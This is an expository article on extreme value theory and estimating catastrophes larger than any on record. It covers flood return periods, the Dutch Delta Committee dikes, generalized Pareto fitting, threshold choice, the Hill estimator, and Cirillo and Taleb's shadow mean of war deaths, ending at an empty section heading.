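# Extreme value theory and the probability of catastrophes larger than any on record

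## Estimating events larger than any in the record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample and with values beyond a high threshold. People use it to estimate how often something such as a river level or storm surge will exceed a size it has rarely or never reached. Engineers who design dikes were among its early users, since a dike has to hold against water higher than any on record. Researchers have since fitted the same kinds of model to deaths in wars, pandemics and natural disasters, and people now cite the results in arguments about risks to humanity.

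### Why the largest event so far is a poor guide

The gauge at Altenahr, on the river Ahr in western Germany, has continuous readings from 1946. In July 2021 a flood destroyed it before the water crested, and 134 people died in the valley. The peak flow was three to more than four times the highest previously measured there, according to ClimateChangePost's *Germany's 2021 flood could have been much worse*. A planner who had prepared for twice the largest measured flood would still have fallen well short.

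High-water marks from a flood in the valley in July 1804 point to a peak of about 1,090 cubic metres per second, close to the reconstructions for 2021. But the official estimate of the valley's flood risk left out that flood and a severe one in 1910, because continuous measurements began only in 1946 (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023, *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*).

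Even without such an omission, the highest flow in 74 years of readings has an even chance of being exceeded in the next 74 years, if the river and the climate stay the same. Each year's highest flow is then an independent draw from one distribution, so the highest of the 148 yearly peaks is equally likely to fall in any of those years. This holds for any distribution, but the size of the new record depends on the distribution's tail, which is the part above a chosen high threshold. The new record could be higher by a centimetre or by a factor of four.

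The absence of an event from the record also proves little. The mathematician David van Dantzig, who advised the Dutch government on its sea dikes, gave a bound in a lecture, *Mathematical Problems Raised by the Flood Disaster 1953* (1954). If an event has not occurred in n independent observations, its probability per observation can be said, with confidence 1 − α, only to be below roughly (1/n) × ln(1/α). For 74 years and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4% a year, so a flood that nobody has seen in 74 years could still happen about once every 25 years on average. Showing by observation alone that its yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without such a flood.

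### Exceedance probability and return period

The exceedance probability of a given size is the probability that an event, or the largest event in a year, exceeds that size. The return period is the average time between events of at least that size, if the rate stays constant. A flood level with an annual exceedance probability of 1% has a return period of 100 years, hence the phrase "100-year flood".

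If years are independent and the annual exceedance probability is p, the chance of no exceedance in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Return period | Annual probability | At least one in 30 years | At least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |
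| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

A 100-year flood thus does not come once every 100 years. In any given century there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A flood last year does not lower the probability this year. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years over a 98-year period.

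After a flood in 1953, van Dantzig and a colleague calculated that the economic heartland of the Netherlands deserved protection against storms that occur once in 125,000 years, which means a 0.0008% chance every year. The committee in charge of the new sea defences kept such figures out of its report. *How High is High Enough?* (Kruizinga and Lewis, 2018) shows from archival records that the committee's members feared people would think the country safe for the next 125,000 years.

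A return period is also an estimate, and for rare events it can be very inaccurate when calculated from only a few decades of data. In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (2022), Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues fitted a standard extreme value distribution to the 74 years of gauge data from the Ahr and estimated a return period of more than 100 million years for the 2021 flood. When they added five floods between 1804 and 1920 that others had reconstructed from historical marks, the estimate fell to about 8,600 years, with a 90% interval from 2,600 to 58,700.

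### The Dutch sea dikes

Until the middle of the twentieth century, Dutch engineers built dikes to the highest water level on record plus about half a metre, according to Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin (2024), in *The 1953 Great Flood*. In 1939 Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the national public works agency, instead counted how often high tides at Hoek van Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, had exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937. When he plotted these frequencies on a logarithmic scale against height, the points lay close to a straight line.

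A straight line on such a plot means that the tail is exponential, so the exceedance probability halves with each further rise of a fixed number of centimetres. At Hoek van Holland, that rise was about 18 cm. One can extend the line past the highest point on the graph to estimate the level of an event larger than any on record.

A government committee had proposed higher dikes before the Second World War, but the German invasion and then reconstruction delayed the work. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge raised the sea at Hoek van Holland to 3.85 metres above the national datum, which is roughly mean sea level, and 1,836 people died in the Netherlands. The government set up the Delta Committee within three weeks. Wemelsfelder made a preliminary extrapolation of 5.2 metres for a 10,000-year storm. Van Dantzig weighed the cost of a higher dike against the expected loss from a breach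 and arrived at about 6 metres. The committee chose 5 metres, with a stated standard of 1 in 10,000 per year.

It is unclear how much the statistics influenced the choice of height. The records went back only seventy years, with gaps, and some committee members doubted that any forecast of future storms could be based on them. Kruizinga and Lewis found the figure of 5 metres in meeting minutes from April 1953, before the main calculations, and conclude that cost did more than the extrapolation to determine the height.

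The extrapolation was also sensitive to choices that the data, all from one tide gauge, could barely settle. When van Dantzig's group kept only the tides from dangerous winter storms, the halving height rose from 18 to about 23 cm. An estimate based only on the gaps between the three highest tides would have been 39 cm, though van Dantzig called it very uncertain. A dike 1.15 metres above the 1953 level cuts the frequency of overtopping 84-fold if the halving height is 18 cm, 32-fold if it is 23 cm and only 8-fold if it is 39 cm.

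### How often and how large

Every estimate of this kind depends on how often events occur and how severe they are. Hoek van Holland has 706 high tides a year, fewer counting only independent ones. The probability that a single tide exceeds some extreme level is tiny, and the probability that at least one does so in a year is roughly the single-tide probability multiplied by the number of independent tides.

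More generally, let λ be the yearly rate of events above a threshold u. The rate of events larger than some much greater size x is then

λ × P(size > x, given size > u).

Suppose that floods above some threshold come every two years on average, and that 1 in 200 of them exceeds a catastrophic level. Catastrophic floods then occur at an average rate of 0.0025 a year, or once every 400 years. If they arrive independently at a constant rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. Halving either the frequency of floods above the threshold or the share of them that is catastrophic would halve the catastrophic rate.

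The computer scientist Aaron Clauset likewise uses separate models for the timing of new wars between states and the number of deaths in each (*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, 2019). Separating the two is useful because several decades of data may be enough to estimate precisely how often events exceed a modest threshold, while estimates of how severe the worst ones are depend on a handful of cases.

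Small events can also change without a matching change in large ones, so a trend in common events is weak evidence about rare ones. USGS's *100 year flood* points out that building on open land raises ordinary floods much more than extreme ones, because in an extreme flood the soil is already saturated and nearly all the rain runs off anyway.

### Thin and heavy tails

Severity is harder to estimate because tails fall at very different speeds. In a thin tail, such as a bell curve's or an exponential distribution's, the exceedance probability drops so fast that values far beyond the usual range practically never occur. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The main example is the power law, in which multiplying the size by a given constant always divides the exceedance probability by the same factor.

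A power law and an exponential tail can agree on ordinary events and differ greatly on extreme ones. Under a power law that starts at size 1 and makes events ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, one event in 10 exceeds size 10 and one in 100 exceeds size 100. An exponential tail that also starts at size 1 and puts one event in 10 above size 10 puts only one in 100 billion above size 100. It would be hard to tell the two apart from a data set of thirty events, none much above 10.

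City populations show how badly a bell curve can underestimate the largest value in a sample. The 600 largest cities in the United States had an average population of 165,719 in the 2000 census. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) compares them with a bell curve of the same average. Under that curve, the largest city should be about the size of Indianapolis, which had 781,870 people, but New York had just over 8 million. A power law fits the same cities well, including New York.

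To show how strange such a distribution is, Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans follow a power law but keep their real average of about 1.7 metres. Most people would be tiny, some would be as tall as a giraffe, and someone would be as tall as the Empire State Building, at 381 metres. If everyone stood in a line in random order, a person walking along it would pass only short people for a very long time, then meet a giant who raises the average height of everyone passed so far.

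When one more value x joins n values with average m, the average moves by (x − m)/(n + 1). Adding the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, to a thousand people who average 1.7 metres raises the average by one millimetre, while adding the 381-metre person raises it by 38 centimetres. If the tail is thin, the largest value grows very slowly as the sample gets bigger, so these jumps soon become negligible, but under a power law it keeps growing along with the sample.

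How quickly the jumps fade depends on the tail exponent, the power at which the exceedance probability falls with size. With an exponent of 1.5, making the typical jump ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many observations. If the exponent is 1 or less, the jumps never fade and the distribution has no finite average. Between very large events, the running average tends to be too low, and a long quiet stretch can look like a lasting decline. Nassim Taleb complains in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that most standard statistical methods rely on theorems for thin tails.

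### Three assumptions

Where there are no data there is no information, so any statistical guarantee out there needs an assumption from somewhere else, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) put it in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. Extreme value theory supplies a fairly mild one, namely that above a high enough threshold most tails look like a member of a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. To use such a curve beyond the largest event on record, one has to assume that

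1. the fitted shape continues beyond the data;
2. the process does not change over time;
3. larger events arise in the same way as smaller ones.

A distribution's good fit to the record does not establish that its shape continues beyond the largest recorded event. Van Dantzig imagined throwing a die many times and measuring, with a small error, how high its top stands above the table. If the die's edges and corners have been ground down, it can occasionally come to rest on an edge, where it stands about 1.4 die-widths high, or on a corner, at about 1.7. Until it does, every reading is close to one die-width, the errors follow a bell curve, and a height of 1.4 looks impossible.

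A stationary process is one whose statistics do not change over time, and the North Sea is not quite stationary. Van Dantzig already listed the rising sea, the sinking land and possible shifts in the paths of storms, and warned that slow changes "might play havoc with all statistical predictions". In 2008 a new Delta Committee advised planning for a regional sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100, as a plausible upper range. If storm surges stayed the same but started from a higher sea, and each extra 23 cm of height halved the chance of a level being exceeded, the 10,000-year level would become a 1,400-year to 200-year level, a change that fitting the old tides more carefully would not reveal.

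Most of the yearly peaks at Altenahr, on the Ahr, came in winter, but the largest historical floods, and the largest in the gauge record before 2021, came in summer. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the extreme floods result from different processes. If so, a curve fitted mostly to winter floods is of little use for estimating how likely they are, and the true probabilities could be much larger than the fitted ones. Even their improved estimate of a return period of 8,600 years looks doubtful, because it implies only about a 2.5% chance that a flood like that of 1804 would recur within 217 years. The Dutch statisticians partly dealt with this problem by sorting storms by month and track before fitting the line. That worked because meteorologists knew which storms were dangerous and the record already contained some of them.

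## The generalized Pareto distribution and how it is fitted

Two limit theorems explain why a single family of curves can approximate the tails of many different distributions. One concerns the largest value in a block of observations, such as a river's highest flow in a year. The other concerns all the values above a high threshold and leads to the generalized Pareto distribution.

### The largest value in a block

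Take n independent draws from the same distribution and call the largest Mₙ. As n grows, Mₙ usually drifts upwards, so to compare its distribution across sample sizes one has to subtract some number bₙ and divide by some number aₙ. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, from papers of 1928 and 1943, limits what can then happen. If there are numbers aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which

P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ z) → G(z) as n → ∞,

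and G does not put all its probability on a single value, then G has one of three forms, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

| Type | G(z) | Tails that lead to it | Shape parameter ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)) | No maximum, but a fall faster than any power law (bell curve, exponential) | 0 |
| Fréchet | exp(−z^(−a)), for z > 0 | Power law with tail exponent a | 1/a |
| Weibull | exp(−(−z)^a), for z < 0 | Finite maximum (uniform distribution) | −1/a |

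The formula G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)) covers all of them, with the case ξ = 0 read as the Gumbel form. In *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many draws tend to a bell curve.

The Gumbel form can be derived from an exponential tail in a few lines. If P(X > x) = e^(−x), then n independent draws all lie below w with probability (1 − e^(−w))ⁿ. On average one of the n draws exceeds ln n, so we measure from that level by writing w = ln n + z. The probability becomes (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. The level that one draw exceeds on average rises from 6.9 to 13.8 as n goes from a thousand to a million. For the Cauchy distribution, which has a power-law tail with exponent 1, it rises from about 318 to 318,000.

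The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from one distribution, but it can still apply when there is some dependence. If the dependence between values fades over a fixed distance, the maxima of blocks longer than that distance are nearly independent, and the theorem applies to them. The theorem fails for a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, because the dependence never fades.

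A limit also has to exist. There is none for a tail that falls as slowly as 1/ln x, though Engelke and colleagues note that a large majority of well-known distributions have one.

### Excesses over a threshold

Using only the largest event in each block discards useful data. If a year has two great floods, only the larger is counted, and the maximum flow from a dry year is of no interest. Wars and pandemics do not fall into natural blocks, and many years have no new one. Most studies of deaths therefore use every event above a threshold u.

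The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, covers this case. It holds under a condition equivalent to the one for maxima, as *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) sets out, and with the same ξ. For some positive scale σ(u) that depends on the threshold,

P((X − u)/σ(u) > y, given X > u) → (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)

as u rises towards the largest possible value, or towards infinity if there is none. In practice one picks a finite threshold and treats the limit as if it were already exact:

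P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). The fitted tail starts at the threshold u. The scale σ has the same units as the data, here deaths, and determines how quickly the probability falls just above the threshold. The shape parameter ξ has no units, and its influence grows with distance from the threshold.

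Both theorems describe limits, so neither specifies how large a block or how high a threshold is enough. The bell curve shows how slow the approach to the limit can be. Its limit has ξ = 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that for all practical purposes a fit to bell-curve data gives a negative ξ. They give a formula for a shape parameter that can approximate the tail better at a finite threshold. For a bell curve, the formula gives about −0.09 when one draw in 740 exceeds the threshold, and still about −0.04 when one in a million does. So a fitted ξ describes the tail around the data, and the tail further out may have a different shape. Log-normal data also have a limit of ξ = 0, but they can look like a power law, with a positive ξ, at any practical threshold.

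### What the shape parameter does

The rest of this section uses an invented record in which 40 events in 200 years each killed more than a threshold of 100,000 people. The fitted scale σ is also 100,000. The table gives the expected number of those 40 events above two larger sizes, and the average size of an event above the threshold.

| ξ | Expected above 200,000 deaths | Expected above 1 million deaths | Average size |
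|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 0 | 167,000 |
| 0 | 15 | 0.005 | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.3 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 22 | 6.7 | infinite |

If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + σ/|ξ|. With ξ = −0.5, no event could kill more than 300,000 people. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, as Wemelsfelder found for the tides at Hoek van Holland. If ξ is positive, the tail far above the threshold is a power law with exponent 1/ξ.

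If 20 of 40 events exceed twice the threshold on average, the count varies by about 3 either way through chance alone. Counts of 18, 20 and 22 are therefore all unsurprising for any ξ between 0.5 and 1.5, and only the few largest events distinguish the curves.

The average becomes infinite at ξ = 1. With this threshold and scale, events ten times as large are then exactly ten times as rare, so events from 100,000 to 1 million deaths contribute as much to the average as events from 1 million to 10 million, or from 10 million to 100 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, and the sum grows without limit. More generally, the average of the p-th power of the size is finite only if ξ is below 1/p. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies this rule to deaths in war. The mean is therefore finite only if ξ is below 1, and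 the variance only if ξ is below ½. If ξ is 0.6, the mean is finite but has no usual error bar, because that is calculated from the variance. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so their true mean must be finite, but an infinite mean in the fitted distribution is a sign that the average of the record is a poor estimate of it.

### Three ways to state the same slope

Power-law studies often report a different number from ξ. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, whose methods many studies of war follow, define the exponent α through the probability density, p(x) ∝ x^(−α). The density is the probability per unit of size, so to get the probability of exceeding x one has to add it up over all larger sizes. That lowers the exponent by one:

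P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−(α − 1)).

The tail exponent is therefore α − 1, and ξ = 1/(α − 1).

| Density exponent α | Tail exponent | ξ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | variance infinite from here down |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | mean infinite from here down |
| 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 | conflicts, Cirillo and Taleb |
| 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.9 | wars between states, Clauset |

Clauset estimated a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 from the 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths (deaths from the fighting itself). *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) still uses that figure. Exponents within one standard error of it correspond to a ξ between about 1.7 and 2.2.

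Mistaking 1.53 for the tail exponent would give a ξ of 0.65 and a finite average. It would also imply that wars ten times as large are 34 times as rare, when under the fitted curve they are only 3.4 times as rare.

### Choosing the threshold

The usual checks rely on a property called threshold stability. If the sizes above a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, then the sizes above any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(v − u). According to *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023), this property also justifies extrapolating beyond the record, since a curve that keeps its shape from one threshold to the next should keep it further out too. The generalized Pareto curve keeps its shape by construction, but one can test whether real data follow it only up to the few largest events.

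One check is the mean excess plot. For each candidate threshold v, take the events above it and average the amounts by which they exceed it. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds and ξ is below 1, the average should be

(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises if ξ is positive and falls if ξ is negative. In the invented record with ξ = 0.5, the mean excess would be 200,000 deaths at the original threshold and would grow by one death for each death added to the threshold. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold beyond which the plot is roughly straight.

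Cirillo and Taleb drew this plot for 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years and found a steep rise, which they took as a sign of a power law. The rise does suggest a heavy tail, but their estimate of ξ is about 1.5. At that value the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, so the formula for the line no longer applies, and the height of the plot depends mostly on the few largest wars.

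The other common check is the parameter stability plot, which shows estimates of ξ, with error bars, at many thresholds. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends the lowest threshold above which the estimates look constant within their error bars, and calls the choice subjective. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) explains why the choice is hard in practice. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so they move together and can look stable by accident. The error bars also widen as the threshold rises, until almost any set of estimates would look constant. Belzile and Davison add that the curve may fit badly even when the estimate is stable. They advise comparing the largest observed events with the sizes that the fitted curve predicts for them.

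A threshold that is too low biases the estimate of ξ by including events for which the limit is still a poor approximation, while one that is too high leaves too few events to estimate ξ precisely. In the invented record with ξ = 1, raising the threshold from 100,000 to 1 million deaths would leave about 4 of the 40 events, and Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20. Lowering the threshold to include 400 events would shrink the error bar on ξ to about a third of its size, but nine-tenths of those events would be smaller than any of the original 40. Whether these smaller events are informative about the largest depends on how wars or pandemics behave, and the error bar does not account for that uncertainty.

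Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and found none that was best across all the distributions in their simulations. They tried most of them on rainfall in the Italian city of Padua, using 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm from the summers of 1878 to 2016. Fourteen procedures that fit a generalized Pareto curve or an extension of it kept between 34 and 663 of those days. Their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall all lay between 108 and 125 mm. This agreement is reassuring for a 100-year event, which is within the range of a 139-summer record, but differences in ξ matter much more for events many times rarer.

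Clauset and his co-authors automated the choice of threshold for power laws. They fit a power law above each possible threshold, measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, and keep the threshold with the smallest such gap. Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 of 95 wars, was chosen this way. Belzile and Davison cite a 2020 analysis in which this rule tended to choose thresholds that were too high, and so discarded some usable events.

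Some statisticians doubt that a correct threshold exists, because in most data the transition from ordinary to extreme values is gradual. One approach is to add a parameter to the curve so that it can bend near the threshold, which allows a lower threshold. But the extra parameter is hard to estimate separately from ξ, so both estimates become more uncertain.

### Maximum likelihood

With the threshold in place, σ and ξ remain. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the pair of values under which the observed sizes would have been most probable. If y₁ to yₙ are the amounts by which n events exceed the threshold, one maximizes

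−n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. But for strongly negative ξ, the expression can grow without limit as the fitted maximum approaches the largest event in the data, so software has to look for a peak elsewhere.

If ξ is above −½ and the number of events n is large, the estimate of ξ is roughly normally distributed around the true value, with a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times as many events. In small samples, the estimates can be substantially biased and the normal approximation may be poor.

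Cirillo and Taleb used this method on their conflicts, counting both soldiers and civilians among the dead. With a threshold of 25,000 deaths, they fitted 331 conflicts and estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.26 to 1.74 and is entirely above 1. The threshold keeps 59% of the conflicts in their data, which is a lot for a method meant for extremes. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, the thresholds that came closest to the right answer usually kept the top 10 to 13% of the data. But Cirillo and Taleb's data already exclude every conflict with 3,000 deaths or fewer, so the 331 are a much smaller share of all conflicts.

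Statisticians have less experience with tails as heavy as those estimated for war. Belzile and Davison found that maximum likelihood performed worse once ξ reached 0.5, and remarked that such tails are rare in applications. The estimates of ξ for war are three to four times that value.

### The Hill estimator

If one is willing to assume that the tail is a power law from the threshold upwards, a simpler estimate is available. Take the n largest events, divide each by the threshold, take logarithms and average them:

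ξ ≈ (1/n) × Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

This is the Hill estimator, which Hill published in 1975. The formula that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman use for the density exponent α is equivalent, since α is 1 plus the reciprocal of this average. Suppose five events are 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50 times the threshold. The logarithms are 0.69, 1.10, 1.61, 2.30 and 3.91, so their average, ξ, is 1.92 and α is 1.52. Without the largest event, ξ would be 1.43.

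Maximum likelihood replaced a less accurate method, in which researchers drew a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line to it. Clauset and his co-authors tested both methods on 10,000 values generated from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. The fitted lines gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50.

The standard error of the Hill estimator is ξ/√n. For 40 events and ξ = 1, that is 0.16, half the 0.32 for the generalized Pareto fit. The extra precision comes from assuming an exact power law, which forces the scale to equal ξ times the threshold. In the invented record with ξ = 0.5, the scale is 100,000 rather than the 50,000 this assumption requires, so the assumption is false near the threshold. The Hill estimate would average 0.77, and extending a power law with that ξ to 100 million deaths would overstate the chance of such an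 event in a century by a factor of about 30.

Adding the same amount to every observation also changes the Hill estimate, because it changes the ratios. This matters less for deaths, which have a natural zero, than for temperatures or water levels. The estimate also tends to vary erratically with the threshold, and plots of it are hard to read. For the Padua rainfall, procedures that relied mostly on the Hill estimator or its variants gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 mm, a far wider range than the generalized Pareto fits gave.

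### Return levels and their intervals

The fitted curve can answer two kinds of question. One can fix a size and ask for its probability, or fix a return period and ask for the size. If events above the threshold come at a rate of λ a year, the size that an event exceeds once in T years on average is

u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1).

This size is called the return level. In the invented record λ is 40/200, or 0.2 a year.

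| ξ | 200-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| 1 | 4.0 million | 20 million |
| 1.5 | 17 million | 189 million |

Going from 200 to 1,000 years multiplies the level by about 2 if ξ is 0.5 and by about 11 if it is 1.5.

An interval of "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" works badly for return levels because it is symmetric. A small increase in ξ raises the return level by much more than an equal decrease lowers it, so the interval should extend further above the estimate than below it. Statisticians often use a profile likelihood interval instead. For each trial value of the return level, they find the best-fitting σ and ξ consistent with that value and calculate the log-likelihood. The 95% interval consists of all trial values for which this log-likelihood is less than 1.92 below its overall maximum. Another option is the bootstrap,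 in which statisticians generate many artificial records from the fitted curve or by resampling the data, refit the distribution to each record, and measure the spread of the resulting return levels.

Analysts usually calculate these intervals with the threshold fixed. Belzile and Davison observe that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in that choice, although it can have a large effect on the result. The calculation also assumes that the curve has the right form, so the intervals are best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

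### Forty events and a catastrophe of 100 million deaths

The invented record can be used to estimate the chance that at least one event in a century kills more than 100 million people. At a rate of 0.2 a year, the expected number of events above the threshold in a century is 20. A size of 100 million exceeds the threshold by 99.9 million, or 999 times the scale, so the probability that an event above the threshold is larger than this is (1 + 999ξ)^(−1/ξ). Multiplying this probability by 20 gives m, the expected number of such events in a century. If events follow a Poisson process, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

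| ξ | Probability per event | Expected number in a century | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500.5^(−2) = 0.000004 | 0.00008 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 1,000^(−1) = 0.001 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1,499.5^(−2/3) = 0.0076 | 0.15 | 14% |

The highest of these chances is about 1,800 times the lowest. With ξ = 0, the chance would be less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Forty events are too few to rule out much of this range. If the estimate of ξ is 1, its standard error is 2/√40, or 0.32, and the 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.62. With the scale fixed at 100,000, the chance of at least one such event in a century is 0.0003% at the bottom of that interval and 19% at the top. In a real fit, a higher ξ tends to come with a lower scale, but allowing for that only narrows the range to roughly 0.0007% to 15%.

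Uncertainty about the frequency of events matters far less. A count of 40 events in 200 years is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true average of about 29 to 54. With ξ = 1, the estimated chance of 2% would then range only from 1.4% to 2.7%.

Estimating ξ to within ±0.1 would take about 1,500 events, or some 7,700 years of records at the same rate, and would put the chance between about 1% and 3.4%. A lower threshold would provide that many events sooner, but much smaller events would then determine the slope of the tail.

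## When losses have a ceiling: infinite means and the shadow mean

Fits to deaths in wars and pandemics give a ξ above 1, which implies an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at about 1.5 from 331 conflicts, and later at 1.62 from 72 epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020). They remark that if the mean number of war deaths really were infinite, the annihilation of humanity would be just a matter of time. But no event can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite, and the fitted curve must become inaccurate somewhere between the largest event on record and the world population.

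Insurers face the same contradiction, because losses cannot exceed all the money in the world. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list studies of nuclear accidents and cyber attacks in which the estimated ξ is about 1.4 to 1.7. They defend infinite-mean models by arguing that these often fit the recorded losses best, and that the average loss may keep growing as more data come in.

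For many purposes the contradiction matters little. The chance that a war kills more than 10 million people hardly depends on the curve's shape near 7 billion deaths. The mean does depend on that shape, because in a tail this heavy a few enormous events account for most of the total. Anyone comparing the cost of prevention with the expected number of deaths therefore has to decide how the tail ends.

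### Moving the ceiling to infinity

Cirillo and Taleb's remedy is to stretch the scale of deaths until the ceiling disappears, fit the tail there, and convert the result back. Let L be the threshold and H the ceiling, here the world population. They first replace each death toll y by

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

The logarithm contains the number of survivors, H − y. Each time z grows by H, the number of survivors falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, so z can grow forever while y approaches H without reaching it. With a ceiling of 7.2 billion, the transformation does the following.

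| Deaths y | Transformed value z |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0001 million |
| 100 million | 100.7 million |
| 1 billion | 1.08 billion |
| 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 7 billion | 25.8 billion |
| 7.2 billion | infinite |

The distribution of z, called the dual distribution, has no maximum, so it can have a power-law tail. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of z above L.

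They then go back to deaths with y = H − (H − L) × e^(−(z − L)/H). The result is a curve that follows the fitted power law over the range of the data and reaches zero at the ceiling:

P(Y > y, given Y > L) = (1 + (ξH/σ) × ln((H − L)/(H − y)))^(−1/ξ).

The average under this curve is finite even when ξ is above 1. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, call it the shadow mean, because it is not immediately visible in the data:

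shadow mean = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^(1/ξ) × Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c), where c = σ/(ξH).

Here Γ(a, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1) × e^(−t) from c to infinity.

### The shadow mean of war deaths

Cirillo and Taleb applied this to their 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015. Most are wars between or within states, but some are mass killings under dictators such as Stalin and Mao. To allow for population growth, they rescaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 228 million. The 38 million deaths they give for China's Three Kingdoms wars, in the third century, become 1.35 billion, or 19% of humanity, the largest share in the data.

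With a threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.587 before the transformation and 1.592 after it, each with a standard error of about 0.127. The shadow mean above the threshold was 36.9 million deaths, against a sample mean of 17.7 million for the same conflicts. They concluded that the average of past wars badly understates the risk. (Their published ξ and σ give only about 30 million when put into the formula, so the 36.9 million probably rests on slightly different estimates.)

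Death tolls from distant centuries are often guesswork. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore tested how much ξ depends on the quality of the data. They made 100,000 copies of the dataset and randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold from each. ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the copies, and fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest, such as the world wars. They also drew 100,000 samples from the data with replacement, and ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5% of them. Choosing different death tolls from the range that historians give changed only the smaller decimals of ξ.

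These checks are good evidence that ξ is above 1 for this list of conflicts. They are less informative about conflicts missing from the list, because removing conflicts at random does not imitate how records are lost: historians are more likely to have lost track of small wars than large ones. The physicist Álvaro Corral raises this objection to the epidemic data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2021).

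The shadow mean is also much less certain than the claim that ξ exceeds 1. The 95% confidence interval for ξ, based on its standard error, is 1.34 to 1.84. With σ held at its published value, the formula gives a shadow mean between about 15 and 54 million deaths over that interval, and the lower end is below the sample mean.

The choice of threshold also matters. Lowering it from 145,000 to 50,000 adds many small conflicts, which should reduce the mean. The sample mean does fall, from 17.7 million to 12.8 million, but the shadow mean stays almost the same, at 36.8 million. The fit at the lower threshold implies a mean of about 51 million for conflicts above 145,000, roughly 40% higher than the fit at the higher threshold gives.

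The exact height of the ceiling matters little by comparison. When Cirillo and Taleb raised it from 7.2 to 9 billion, the shadow mean rose from 36.9 to 40.4 million. With a ceiling H this far above the threshold, the shadow mean grows roughly as H^(1 − 1/ξ), or H^0.37 for these data. Raising the ceiling by 25% therefore raises the shadow mean by only about 9%.

### The shape of the tail near the ceiling

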